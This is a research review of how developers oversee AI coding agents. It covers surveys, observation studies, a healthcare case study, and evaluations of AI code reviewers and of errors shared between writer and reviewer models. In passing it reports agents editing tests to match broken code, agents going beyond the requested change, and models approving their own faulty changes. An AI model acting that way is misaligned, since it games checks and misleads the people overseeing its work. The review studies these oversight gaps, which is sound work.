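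JetBrains identified a group, about 31% of developers, for whom agents wrote 84% of the code on average. For another group of about 23%, agents wrote only about 10%. JetBrains' post doesn't report how much of this code anyone checked, but the same reviewing habit can leave a larger share of a developer's code unread when agents write more of it. If a developer at each group's average left a tenth of the agent's code unread, both could truthfully say that they review most of it, but the unread part would make up 8.4% of all the first developer's code and 1% of the second's.

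### Trust that depends on the question

Sonar also reported that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct. The 96% includes everyone who didn't completely agree that they trusted the code, even those who somewhat agreed.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which came out in October and drew 30,903 responses, seems to show the opposite. It reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output. The question, which 14,304 people answered, was how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" as part of their workflow.

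| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 1% |

The 87% combines all answers that begin with "I trust it", including those with strict conditions. Suppose Ruth believes that nine out of ten of her agent's changes are correct, and is happy to use them when she can test them. She would be among both Sonar's 96% who don't fully trust AI code and Stack Overflow's 87% who have some trust in it.

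The 87% isn't directly comparable with the 31% from a year earlier, though Stack Overflow describes the change as a huge increase. The 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output and offered different answers, without these conditions. Some of the people who trust the output only when they can easily verify it might well have chosen distrust in 2025. Developers may have come to trust AI more, particularly as the tools improved, but the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure by how much. The 2025 survey was also larger, with 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag (2026). Respondents chose to take part in both years, so they aren't a random sample of developers, as Our World in Data notes of the annual survey.

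The *Survey Questions* from Google's DORA program include a third version, in which respondents rate how much they trusted the quality of AI-generated code over the last three months, from "not at all" to "a great deal". This scale makes it easier to track the strength of trust over time, but it doesn't show what the trust depends on. Nearly half of Stack Overflow's respondents gave answers showing that their trust depends on being able to check.

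### How distrust and unchecked code coexist

Sonar's figures show that some developers don't fully trust AI code but don't always check it. If 96% don't fully trust it and 14% disagree that they always check it, at least 10% gave both answers. The overlap is at least 48% if it includes everyone who didn't completely agree that they always check. Giving both answers isn't necessarily careless or inconsistent.

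Trust is a general opinion about the code, but developers decide whether to check each change separately. Ruth could distrust two changes equally and still sensibly skip checking a button's color while reading the renewal function closely, because a fault in the function would do more harm. A survey question about all code together doesn't separate these cases.

A developer may also express distrust by choosing what to delegate. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 67% of developers used AI to generate code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes an earlier Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 people, in which 82% worried about agents' accuracy and security and most organisations limited what agents could do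 alone. Such limits reduce the damage from a missed fault, so a developer who distrusts the agent could still reasonably check less.

Some developers expect another check to catch what they miss. In Sonar's survey, 57% of respondents said their company or team checked AI-written code with static analysis, which examines code without running it. Others rely on tests or a colleague's review of the pull request. This can work well if the checks find different faults, but it works badly if the developer relies on a colleague to read the code and the colleague assumes the developer has already read it.

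The most worrying explanation is that developers want to check but can't. In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Finding such faults takes time, and many reviewers at Newman and colleagues' company felt pressure to go faster. A developer in this position might distrust the code more each month and still read less of it. Surveys that measure only trust would then be falsely reassuring, because people would mistake growing distrust for more careful checking.

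### Bottlenecks and sponsors

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), an article on the technology site VentureBeat, described LeadDev's *AI Code Review Report 2026*, a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 325 finished the survey. Code review capacity was the single biggest bottleneck in software delivery according to 45% of respondents. Half said that developers opened at least 25% more pull requests than before their organisation adopted AI coding tools.

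Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI code and applied them consistently. About 47% said their organisation relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written, though these organisations may also have used human reviewers.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. Its chief executive told Kerner that review is now "the only gate left". Other companies have found bottlenecks in the kind of work their own products help with. Undo works on AI tools for finding the causes of bugs. A survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes conducted for Undo found that the main bottleneck was debugging, understanding and maintaining code, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure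 Rates* (2026). Sonar, which sells tools for verifying code, found a "verification bottleneck".

These results could all be honest, since review, debugging and verification overlap, and someone else has to debug the faults a reviewer misses. But a sponsor can influence the result without changing any answers, by choosing which problems to ask about and which percentage to put in the headline. Sonar led with the 48% who completely agreed that they always check, rather than the 75% who agreed at least somewhat. Sonar also reports that users of its product are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. Companies that buy such tools may have been more careful to begin with, so this is weak evidence that the product prevents outages.

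The two surveys with less obvious commercial interests somewhat support the idea that review is under strain. Wu and colleagues, who work at universities, found that 69% of their respondents thought line-by-line review couldn't keep up. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, far more people said keeping up had become harder than said it had become easier. But neither survey asked people to choose between review and other bottlenecks, so LeadDev's 45% figure has no independent confirmation.

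A respondent's job can affect the answers as much as the survey's sponsor does. Atlassian, which makes project management software, found that engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Leaders may see more of the faults that developers miss, or they may count work that developers regard as ordinary programming. Sonar's and LeadDev's surveys both included managers or leaders, so some respondents may have described their team's habits rather than their own.

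## Interviews and case studies of how developers decide what to check

Survey percentages show little about how developers choose what to read when they can't read everything an agent writes. Some researchers have instead watched developers work or interviewed them at length. These studies are small and didn't count missed faults, so they are better evidence of what developers choose to check than of whether those choices work.

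### Reading the changes or watching the program

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 professional developers work with agents for 45 minutes each. The developers chose their own tasks and talked through what they were doing. The researchers then interviewed them, and separately surveyed 99 experienced developers. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people trust the AI instead of carefully reviewing its code.

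Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working in areas they knew well. Three others, who had unfamiliar tasks, told the agent what they wanted and didn't necessarily read the code, but they monitored its decisions and tried out the program. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The remaining developer wrote his own code and used the agent mainly for explanations.

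The developers also limited how much the agent did at once. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. In the library example, Ruth might ask for the database column and check it before asking for the button. Each diff would then be short enough to read, but she would have to stay at her desk.

These developers may have been more careful than usual because a researcher was watching. The study also dates from August to October 2025, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that better tools may since have reduced the need to read every line.

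Developers do much of this checking before there is any code to review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers and describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Pull request records mostly capture only the final review.

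### From a few hundred lines to 20,000

Reading every change becomes much harder as the agent produces more. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 others. All of them built coding agents, and 18 of the 20 interviewees also used agents in their daily work.

One interviewee said that a week's commits used to contain a few hundred lines and now contained 10,000 or 20,000. "There is really no way to read it," the interviewee said, adding that people had started to give up. A careful reader who gets through 300 lines an hour would need about 33 hours to read 10,000 lines and about 67 to read 20,000.

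This is one person's estimate, and it isn't clear whether it describes one developer or a team. Developers at the company that ordered a doubling of output averaged about 12,500 changed lines a month, so the interviewee's figure is better treated as extreme than as typical.

Some interviewees knowingly put off understanding the code. One would run it and move on if it worked, but expected to suffer later when it needed restructuring. Lyu and colleagues say a team takes on "comprehension debt" when it accepts code before anyone can explain it or change it safely. When such code fails, some developers give the bug back to an agent and rely on tests to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. Only 54% of survey respondents rated this approach effective, the lowest figure among the 12 practices covered.

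### How stakes and familiarity guide attention

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, which provides the most detailed evidence on what reviewers look for. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by the same researchers, describes the same recruitment and sample, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

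Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed the automatic checks. The answers depended strongly on the stakes. The table gives the share who said likely or very likely.

| Type of change | Written by a person | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
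| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gaps between the columns may be exaggerated, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about further human explanation. The differences between the rows are more convincing. Respondents were far more willing to accept a documentation change than a security change, whoever had written it.

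Deciding which changes to check by their stakes fails if a change does more than its label suggests. Eight of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed said agents sometimes did more than asked, such as rewriting whole sections of code. Ruth might skim a change called "tidy up the loans page" and miss that it also altered the renewal limit.

Added tests are another weak point. Most respondents would accept them without further explanation, even from an AI, but reviewers then use those tests to judge riskier code. Suppose Owen approves the agent's renewal tests because tests seem harmless. When he later reviews the renewal function, he may be reassured that it passes them, even though none of them covers a loan with exactly two renewals.

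Developers can also go wrong when they choose how to check code by how familiar it is. In the observations, developers read the code when they knew the area and relied more on the running program when they didn't. This is understandable, since reading unfamiliar code is slow, but it means they inspect code least where they have the least knowledge to fall back on. One of the three developers on unfamiliar tasks was building a login system and checked it through its user interface without reviewing the diffs. That check could miss a security flaw, because a login page can correctly reject a wrong password while the data is still accessible another way.

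Reviewers also consider whether they know the person responsible for a change. Of Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 78% said the author's track record influenced their initial trust in human-written changes, and 58% said the expertise of the person who prompted the AI did so for AI-written ones. However, reviewers can't tell from an expert's name on a pull request whether the expert read it.

### Size, tests and explanations

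The size of a change influenced initial trust for 58% of respondents when an AI had written the code and for 45% when a person had. About half said they were more likely to postpone or skip very large AI pull requests that weren't divided into clear parts. Smaller changes are easier to read, but a short diff can still hide a serious fault, like the one in Ruth's renewal limit.

Respondents found passing tests a less persuasive reason to approve AI-written code than human-written code. When asked what most often convinced them that they had checked enough, 41% chose tests of the risky behavior for human-written changes and 24% did for AI-written ones. The share who instead relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases was 28% for human-written changes and 55% for AI-written ones. Respondents still used tests to investigate AI-written changes.

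Others seem to trust tests more. Some of the 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated test results as guarantees that the code was correct. The experiments with silent defects show that this is unsafe. Osmani (2026), a software engineer, warns in *Agentic Code Review* that an agent may break something and then edit the test to match the broken behavior. He recommends reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code.

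The agent's summary helps developers see what it tried to do, but it can repeat the agent's misunderstanding. Only 9% of respondents said an explanation was what most often convinced them to approve an AI-written change. About 65% said a vague or generic AI-written description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review. A specific, fluent description wouldn't put them off in this way, but an agent can write one whether or not the code is right.

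Neat code may have a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to help analyse a sample of 3,100 web articles and Reddit discussions about code review. Some practitioners wrote that polished code made reviewers less careful, while others said they read AI code more suspiciously because it looked so confident. These are opinions, and some of the posts may themselves be AI-written, so they are useful as hypotheses to test but don't show how common either reaction is.

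Reviewers may also be less strict in practice than they say they are. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they couldn't fully verify part of it in the time available, compared with 19% for a human-written change. Yet in the company records that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented only slightly more on AI-written pull requests than on others. The respondents may work on different kinds of projects from those in the records, but some were probably describing the review they would like to do.

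### Who has to prove that a change is right

About 78% of the same respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Rahman and colleagues also analysed 128 written answers about differences in effort between authors and reviewers. In 43% of them, reviewers described strain or frustration at having to do work the author had passed on to them, such as debugging and thinking through unusual cases. One objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

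The person who requested a change can often check it more easily than a reviewer can. Ruth knows that members may renew a loan only twice, while Owen may have to work out the rule from the code. If she writes the rule in the pull request and includes the result of trying a third renewal, Owen can check her evidence instead of working out what she wanted.

Many reviewers try to have the submitter do this work. Before starting a review, about 42% of respondents looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the AI-written code. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted an AI-written change with little thought, 56% would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood it. But a submitter can also ask an agent to explain why the code should work, so an explanation is easier to fake than a result the reviewer can reproduce.

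### A healthcare platform whose operator couldn't read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a project in which reading all the code was never realistic. A woman with no formal training in software engineering used Claude Code to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled note-taking, scheduling, payroll, access control and backups. The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records, where these existed.

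The operator developed her way of working through trial and error. For each new feature, she described what she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent began each session by rereading a rulebook of lessons from earlier work. After it wrote the code, the change had to pass the project's tests, and a separate agent that hadn't seen the conversation reviewed it. She then tried the feature in staging, a private copy of the platform, and decided whether to release it. The coding agents had no access to the live data.

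For difficult decisions, she separately asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same question. She also had fresh agents audit wider parts of the system. When she confirmed a fault, she asked the agent to fix it, look for similar faults and add a test where it made sense.

She didn't trust a test just because it passed. To check one, she had the fault recreated and made sure the test failed. Ruth could do the same by putting the third-renewal fault back into her website. This is a good check for someone who can't read code, but it works only for faults that somebody has already thought of.

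Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with 84 items from public security guidance and US health-privacy rules. The project had a relevant check for 69 of them (82%), although nobody had consulted those documents while drawing up the checks. That is a respectable result for an untrained operator, though the AI models may have learned the guidance in training. Having these checks does not show that the platform was secure.

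Ferris and Bonilla don't report how many faults in the platform's code this process caught. The incidents they describe are failures of the checks themselves. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another monitor wrongly classified a long-running job as broken and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

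The pass rate in one report included only checks that had returned a result. If ten of 50 checks stopped running and 39 of the other 40 passed, the report would show a pass rate of 97.5%, although only 78% of the 50 checks had passed. The operator could have guarded against this by comparing the number of results with the number she expected.

She could judge a scheduling page by using it, but she couldn't see whether a backup would work or an audit had finished. For those, she had to rely on other software, which could also be wrong. Testing a backup by restoring from it would have given stronger evidence than a message saying the backup had run.

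The case shows that someone can keep control over what an agent releases without reading its code, but it is unknown whether that control kept the platform safe. The case can't show how many faults remained, because there was no complete list of them and no comparison with a trained developer. The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same things it did.

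### The dispute over reading every line

Some developers consider reading the agent's code part of being responsible for it. One respondent to Huang and colleagues' survey reads every line before accepting it, and another reviews the agent's work independently because they are accountable for everything delivered.

Reading all the code also has a practical use, because it can reveal things that nobody asked for. Tests and trials usually miss these, since they cover what someone thought to specify. If Ruth's agent had added code that sent members' addresses to an outside service, the renewal feature could still have worked as expected.

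Developers also learn a system well enough to repair it by reading its code. Agarwal and colleagues report that practitioners warned that people who review only the overall design never understand the system in detail, which makes later reviews harder. Students who built a web page with an agent scored lower on comprehension, which is consistent with this concern, but nobody has shown how much understanding professional teams lose over several years.

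Osmani argues that there is now too much code for a person to read every line. He recommends reviewing code more closely when a fault could do more harm, and keeping a person responsible for each merge. As an extreme example, he describes Kun Chen, a solo developer who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen puts his effort into detailed plans, and an automated gate checks the code before it merges. Osmani warns that this approach would be dangerous for a team with many users or an old, complicated system.

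When time is fixed, requiring developers to read everything can make their checking worse. Suppose Ruth has four hours to check 4,000 changed lines, 400 of which control members' accounts. If she reads everything at the same pace, she spends 24 minutes on those 400 lines. She could spend two hours on them instead, but she would have to skim the rest, and this helps only if she has judged correctly which lines matter.

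Reading every line also doesn't guarantee that developers will catch defects. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most silent defects, even in single functions they could read in full. This weakens the case for relying on reading alone, but it doesn't show that tests would do better, since most of those participants had run tests too.

People who favor checking how code behaves sometimes compare agents with compilers, which translate code into instructions a computer can run. One interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study recalled that programmers at first wanted to check the compiler's output and later stopped. But as Ferris and Bonilla point out, engineers developed other strong checks on compilers, including mathematical proofs and standard test suites. A compiler also starts from an exact program, whereas an agent has to infer what an incomplete request means and may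 change its own tests.

Checking behavior can therefore reliably replace reading the code when the developer can state the requirement exactly and test it independently of the agent. Ruth could decide before the agent starts that a loan renewed once before must be renewable and a loan renewed twice must not be. She could then find the fault by trying both loans, without opening the diff. A rule that no member may see another member's loans is much harder to cover with a few trials, because the data could leak through any page or command. For that rule, Ruth or someone with the right expertise should still read the code that controls access.

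## Studies of AI reviewers and other aids to human review

Developers who can't read all of their agents' code need help deciding what to check, or a tool that checks some of it for them. Companies now sell AI reviewers that comment on pull requests, and researchers have built tools that summarise an agent's changes or point out the riskiest parts. These aids improve checking if they help the same people catch a larger share of the faults in more code in the same amount of time. But they could also just lead people to approve changes sooner. Most studies can't distinguish between these effects because they measure either how quickly changes get through review or how many faults the AI finds by itself.

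### GitHub's AI reviewer and maintainers' workload

GitHub released its Copilot reviewer to the public in February 2025. It comments on a pull request, but a maintainer, who helps look after the project, still decides whether to merge it. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 maintainers who started using the reviewer with 1,902 who didn't. Their data covers 3,937 public projects, mostly written in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. They measured how each maintainer's work changed after adopting the reviewer and subtracted the change over the same months among maintainers who hadn't adopted it.

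Maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests after adoption, with about 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising. Most of these bots follow fixed rules to do routine maintenance. AI agents' own accounts opened only 1.7% of the pull requests, though people may have submitted agent-written code under their own names.

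Maintainers therefore didn't have fewer pull requests to review, though they may have had slightly fewer lines of human-submitted code. The number of human-submitted pull requests rose by about 8%, but each had 14% fewer added lines (1.08 × 0.86 ≈ 0.93). Neither figure measures the hours people spent reviewing.

The AI reviewer may not have caused the extra pull requests. Maintainers chose when to start using it, and some probably did so because they expected a busy month. That could produce a jump in the first month on its own.

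Xu and colleagues found that projects merged average-sized pull requests at about a 16% higher rate when Copilot had reviewed them, but the difference shrank as the changes got larger. Bot pull requests that Copilot had reviewed merged more slowly than pull requests it hadn't reviewed, but the unreviewed group included human work, so bots' changes may take longer to merge with or without Copilot. The study had no count of missed faults, so the faster merges could reflect either better checking or less checking.

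### Heavy workloads and the use of AI review

At the large company that Newman and colleagues surveyed, developers who had ever personally used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who hadn't.

AI review may still save time, because the busiest reviewers have the most reason to adopt it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. If AI cut such a reviewer's load from eight hours to six, he would still spend more time reviewing than a colleague who did three hours without it. The company also had few people to compare with, since only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review.

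About 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But 54% said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been inadequate because they relied on AI. Newman and colleagues found strategies that developers considered helpful for the other main problems with AI review, but none for overreliance.

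An experiment that randomly gave some reviewers AI comments would be much better evidence. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and didn't save time. The AI's comments also changed where the developers looked. The study predates today's AI reviewers, which catch many more faults, so its results may no longer hold.

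### Faults caught and false alarms

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from public projects, each containing a bug that people later found and fixed. Each AI reviewer examined the original change without being told it had a bug. A panel of three AI models then judged whether any of the reviewer's five most serious findings described that bug.

The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. The second figure is more encouraging because those bugs had got past whatever review the projects did.

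Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on a company's private code, where the reviewer more often needed to know about the rest of the project. The models may also have seen the public projects' fixes during training. However, in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), an Opus model accepted wrong changes more often when it could fully recall the correct fix. The models in that experiment accepted fewer wrong changes when set to put more effort into each review.

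An AI reviewer that catches most defects may not save people much work if it also rejects a lot of good code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of eight AI models on changes to scientific software. The model the researchers chose caught 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached it, but it also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. Other models rejected far fewer correct changes but caught fewer defects.

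Suppose a team used that model to screen 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and it performed equally well. It would flag about 49 faulty changes and 551 good ones. People could skip the other 400 and miss only about one fault. But only about 8% of the changes they examined would be faulty, so they might start dismissing the warnings.

Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. These rates don't measure accuracy, because developers can reject a correct suggestion or accept a bad one. Newer AI reviewers may also do better.

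### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistakes

Many organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. The review catches fewer mistakes if the reviewer tends to misunderstand the same things as the writer. Models from one family share much of their training, and even models from different companies may have learned from similar material.

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, the first will miss 20 in a change that contains 100. The number that gets past both depends on how many of those 20 the second checker catches.

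| Relationship between the checkers' errors | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 4 |
| Partly shared | 60% | 12 |
| Identical | 100% | 20 |

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their errors are independent, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they miss exactly the same faults, together they still miss 20%. They could also miss fewer than 4% if each was good at catching the faults the other tended to miss.

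*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how often two AI reviewers miss the same errors, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. In one round, a fresh session of the same model found 56 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, compared with the roughly 96 expected if their misses had been independent. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors, but 69% of those that the Claude session had missed.

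Two reviews by the Claude model found only 64 errors, so replacing one with a GPT-5.4 review clearly helped. Some of that improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using two different models. One review from each model did only slightly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, and the difference could be due to chance. Song also used an automatic matching method that could credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the error.

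Review by a different model can make the code worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave two models 116 programming problems and let the reviewer rewrite the solution without running it. The table shows the share of solutions that passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
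| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. But when it reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13 that had worked. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more here than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code. Both models are now old, and a reviewer that can run tests should break less working code.

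Models also differ greatly in how well they judge their own work. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), ten models updated old code and then judged whether it still behaved the same way. In 262 cases the behavior had changed, and the model approved its own change in 83 of them (32%). Five of the models missed almost none of their own errors, while the other five missed between 20% and 100%. A team therefore can't assume whether self-review works without testing the particular model.

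Human reviewers can also end up missing the same problems as the AI reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, which can lead people to overlook problems that a system doesn't flag. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already mentioned any issue worth mentioning. In the worked example, if the first checker is an AI and Owen reads only the lines it flags, he will miss all 20 faults it missed, however skilled he is. He could examine the riskiest code before opening the AI's comments, but that would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

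### Tools that direct a reviewer's attention

Some tools are designed to show developers what to examine, and leave the judgement to them. Rasoi draws a map of how the parts of a program connect and colors the parts and connections that the agent added, modified or removed. The developer can start with the whole system and zoom in on individual components. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to use the tool on their own projects for a week.

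The map helped some of them notice faults. One had asked an agent to make an app more robust and saw from the map that the agent had also removed a sound that warned users. Another had asked the agent to split a program into modules, but the map showed no new ones, and the code was broken when he ran it.

Ten of the 12 said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding, while only two said it made them trust the agent more. That is a good sign if it means they relied less on the agent's account of its work. But Sahni and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't count missed faults, and in earlier experiments confidence was a poor guide to missed defects. A map of the program's structure is also unlikely to expose a fault like Ruth's third renewal.

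A system at Meta looks for differences between what the developer asked for and what the agent did. It infers her intent from her conversation with the agent and related documents. Separately, it writes a plain description of what changed in the code, and compares that description with her intent. If Ruth asked for at most two renewals and the system described the code as allowing three, it could flag the mismatch. It would miss the fault if it wrote only that the code "limits renewals". The system also ranks the sections of a change that most need a person's attention.

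*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) found that the system's ratings of such mismatches agreed closely with people's ratings on 118 changes. During a gradual rollout, showing developers these ratings was associated with a further 5.76-point fall in mismatches. That is some evidence that developers acted on the warnings, but it doesn't show how many faults they caught. The paper also reports that nobody has traced a defect to a change that its author reviewed with the system. This is weak evidence of safety unless one knows how many such changes there were and how many defects to expect.

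Even a helpful tool can take reviewers' attention away from the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers saw AI-written fixes based on their own comments. Reviews took longer, apparently because reviewers felt they had to check the fixes too. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to. The trial measured time, so it can't show whether the extra checking caught any bad fixes.

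JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes marking each section of a change with signals of its risk and the AI's confidence. The idea came from design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43. It is still a proposal and would help only if the signals were accurate. For example, a mistaken low-risk label on the renewal function could make Ruth's fault harder to find.

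### Tests, smaller changes and plans

Tests that an agent writes for its own code can repeat its misunderstanding. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which AI-written tests reflected the mistakes of the model that wrote them, while human errors were more varied. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled experiments on whether human-validated tests, statements of who is responsible for a change, and summaries of how the change was made affect approval decisions.

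Some indirect evidence suggests that smaller changes are easier to review well. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were worse at catching bugs in larger pull requests, and people may be too. But dividing a 1,200-line change into six parts doesn't reduce the number of lines to read, and a reviewer who sees the parts on different days may miss a fault in how they fit together.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, only 11% of respondents named limits on size or complexity among their two most helpful strategies, partly because only 18% had used such limits or seen them used. About six in ten of that 18% chose them, which is close to the roughly two thirds of people familiar with self-review before submission who chose that practice. The survey collected opinions about what helps and didn't test whether either practice caught more faults.

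A plan that a developer reviews before the agent writes any code can also help later reviewers. Newman and colleagues interviewed an engineering manager who asks his team to keep a document with each change that explains the design and the reasons for it. None of these studies compared the faults that reviewers caught with and without a plan.

### Audits of what developers understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether people at companies that develop advanced AI understand the work they have approved. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, study it, and then question the team responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the questions.

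For each important aspect of the design and code, at least one person on the team would have to explain it adequately. The auditors would ask what the team had understood when it approved the work, so that last-minute study wouldn't count. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the gap in its understanding.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If a share p of all the work would fail, and they choose n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

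1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give about a 99% chance of finding a failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Auditors could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with fairly few audits, but they would probably miss an occasional change that nobody understood. Even 17 audits would take about 25 hours of meetings, plus the auditors' preparation.

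Expecting an audit might also make developers check more carefully at the time. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. But the audits themselves are untested, and a team can pass one with faulty code. Ruth could correctly explain the renewal rule, the database column and her reasons for the design without noticing that the code allows a third renewal. An auditor would be more likely to expose the fault by asking her to work through what the function does with a loan already renewed twice.
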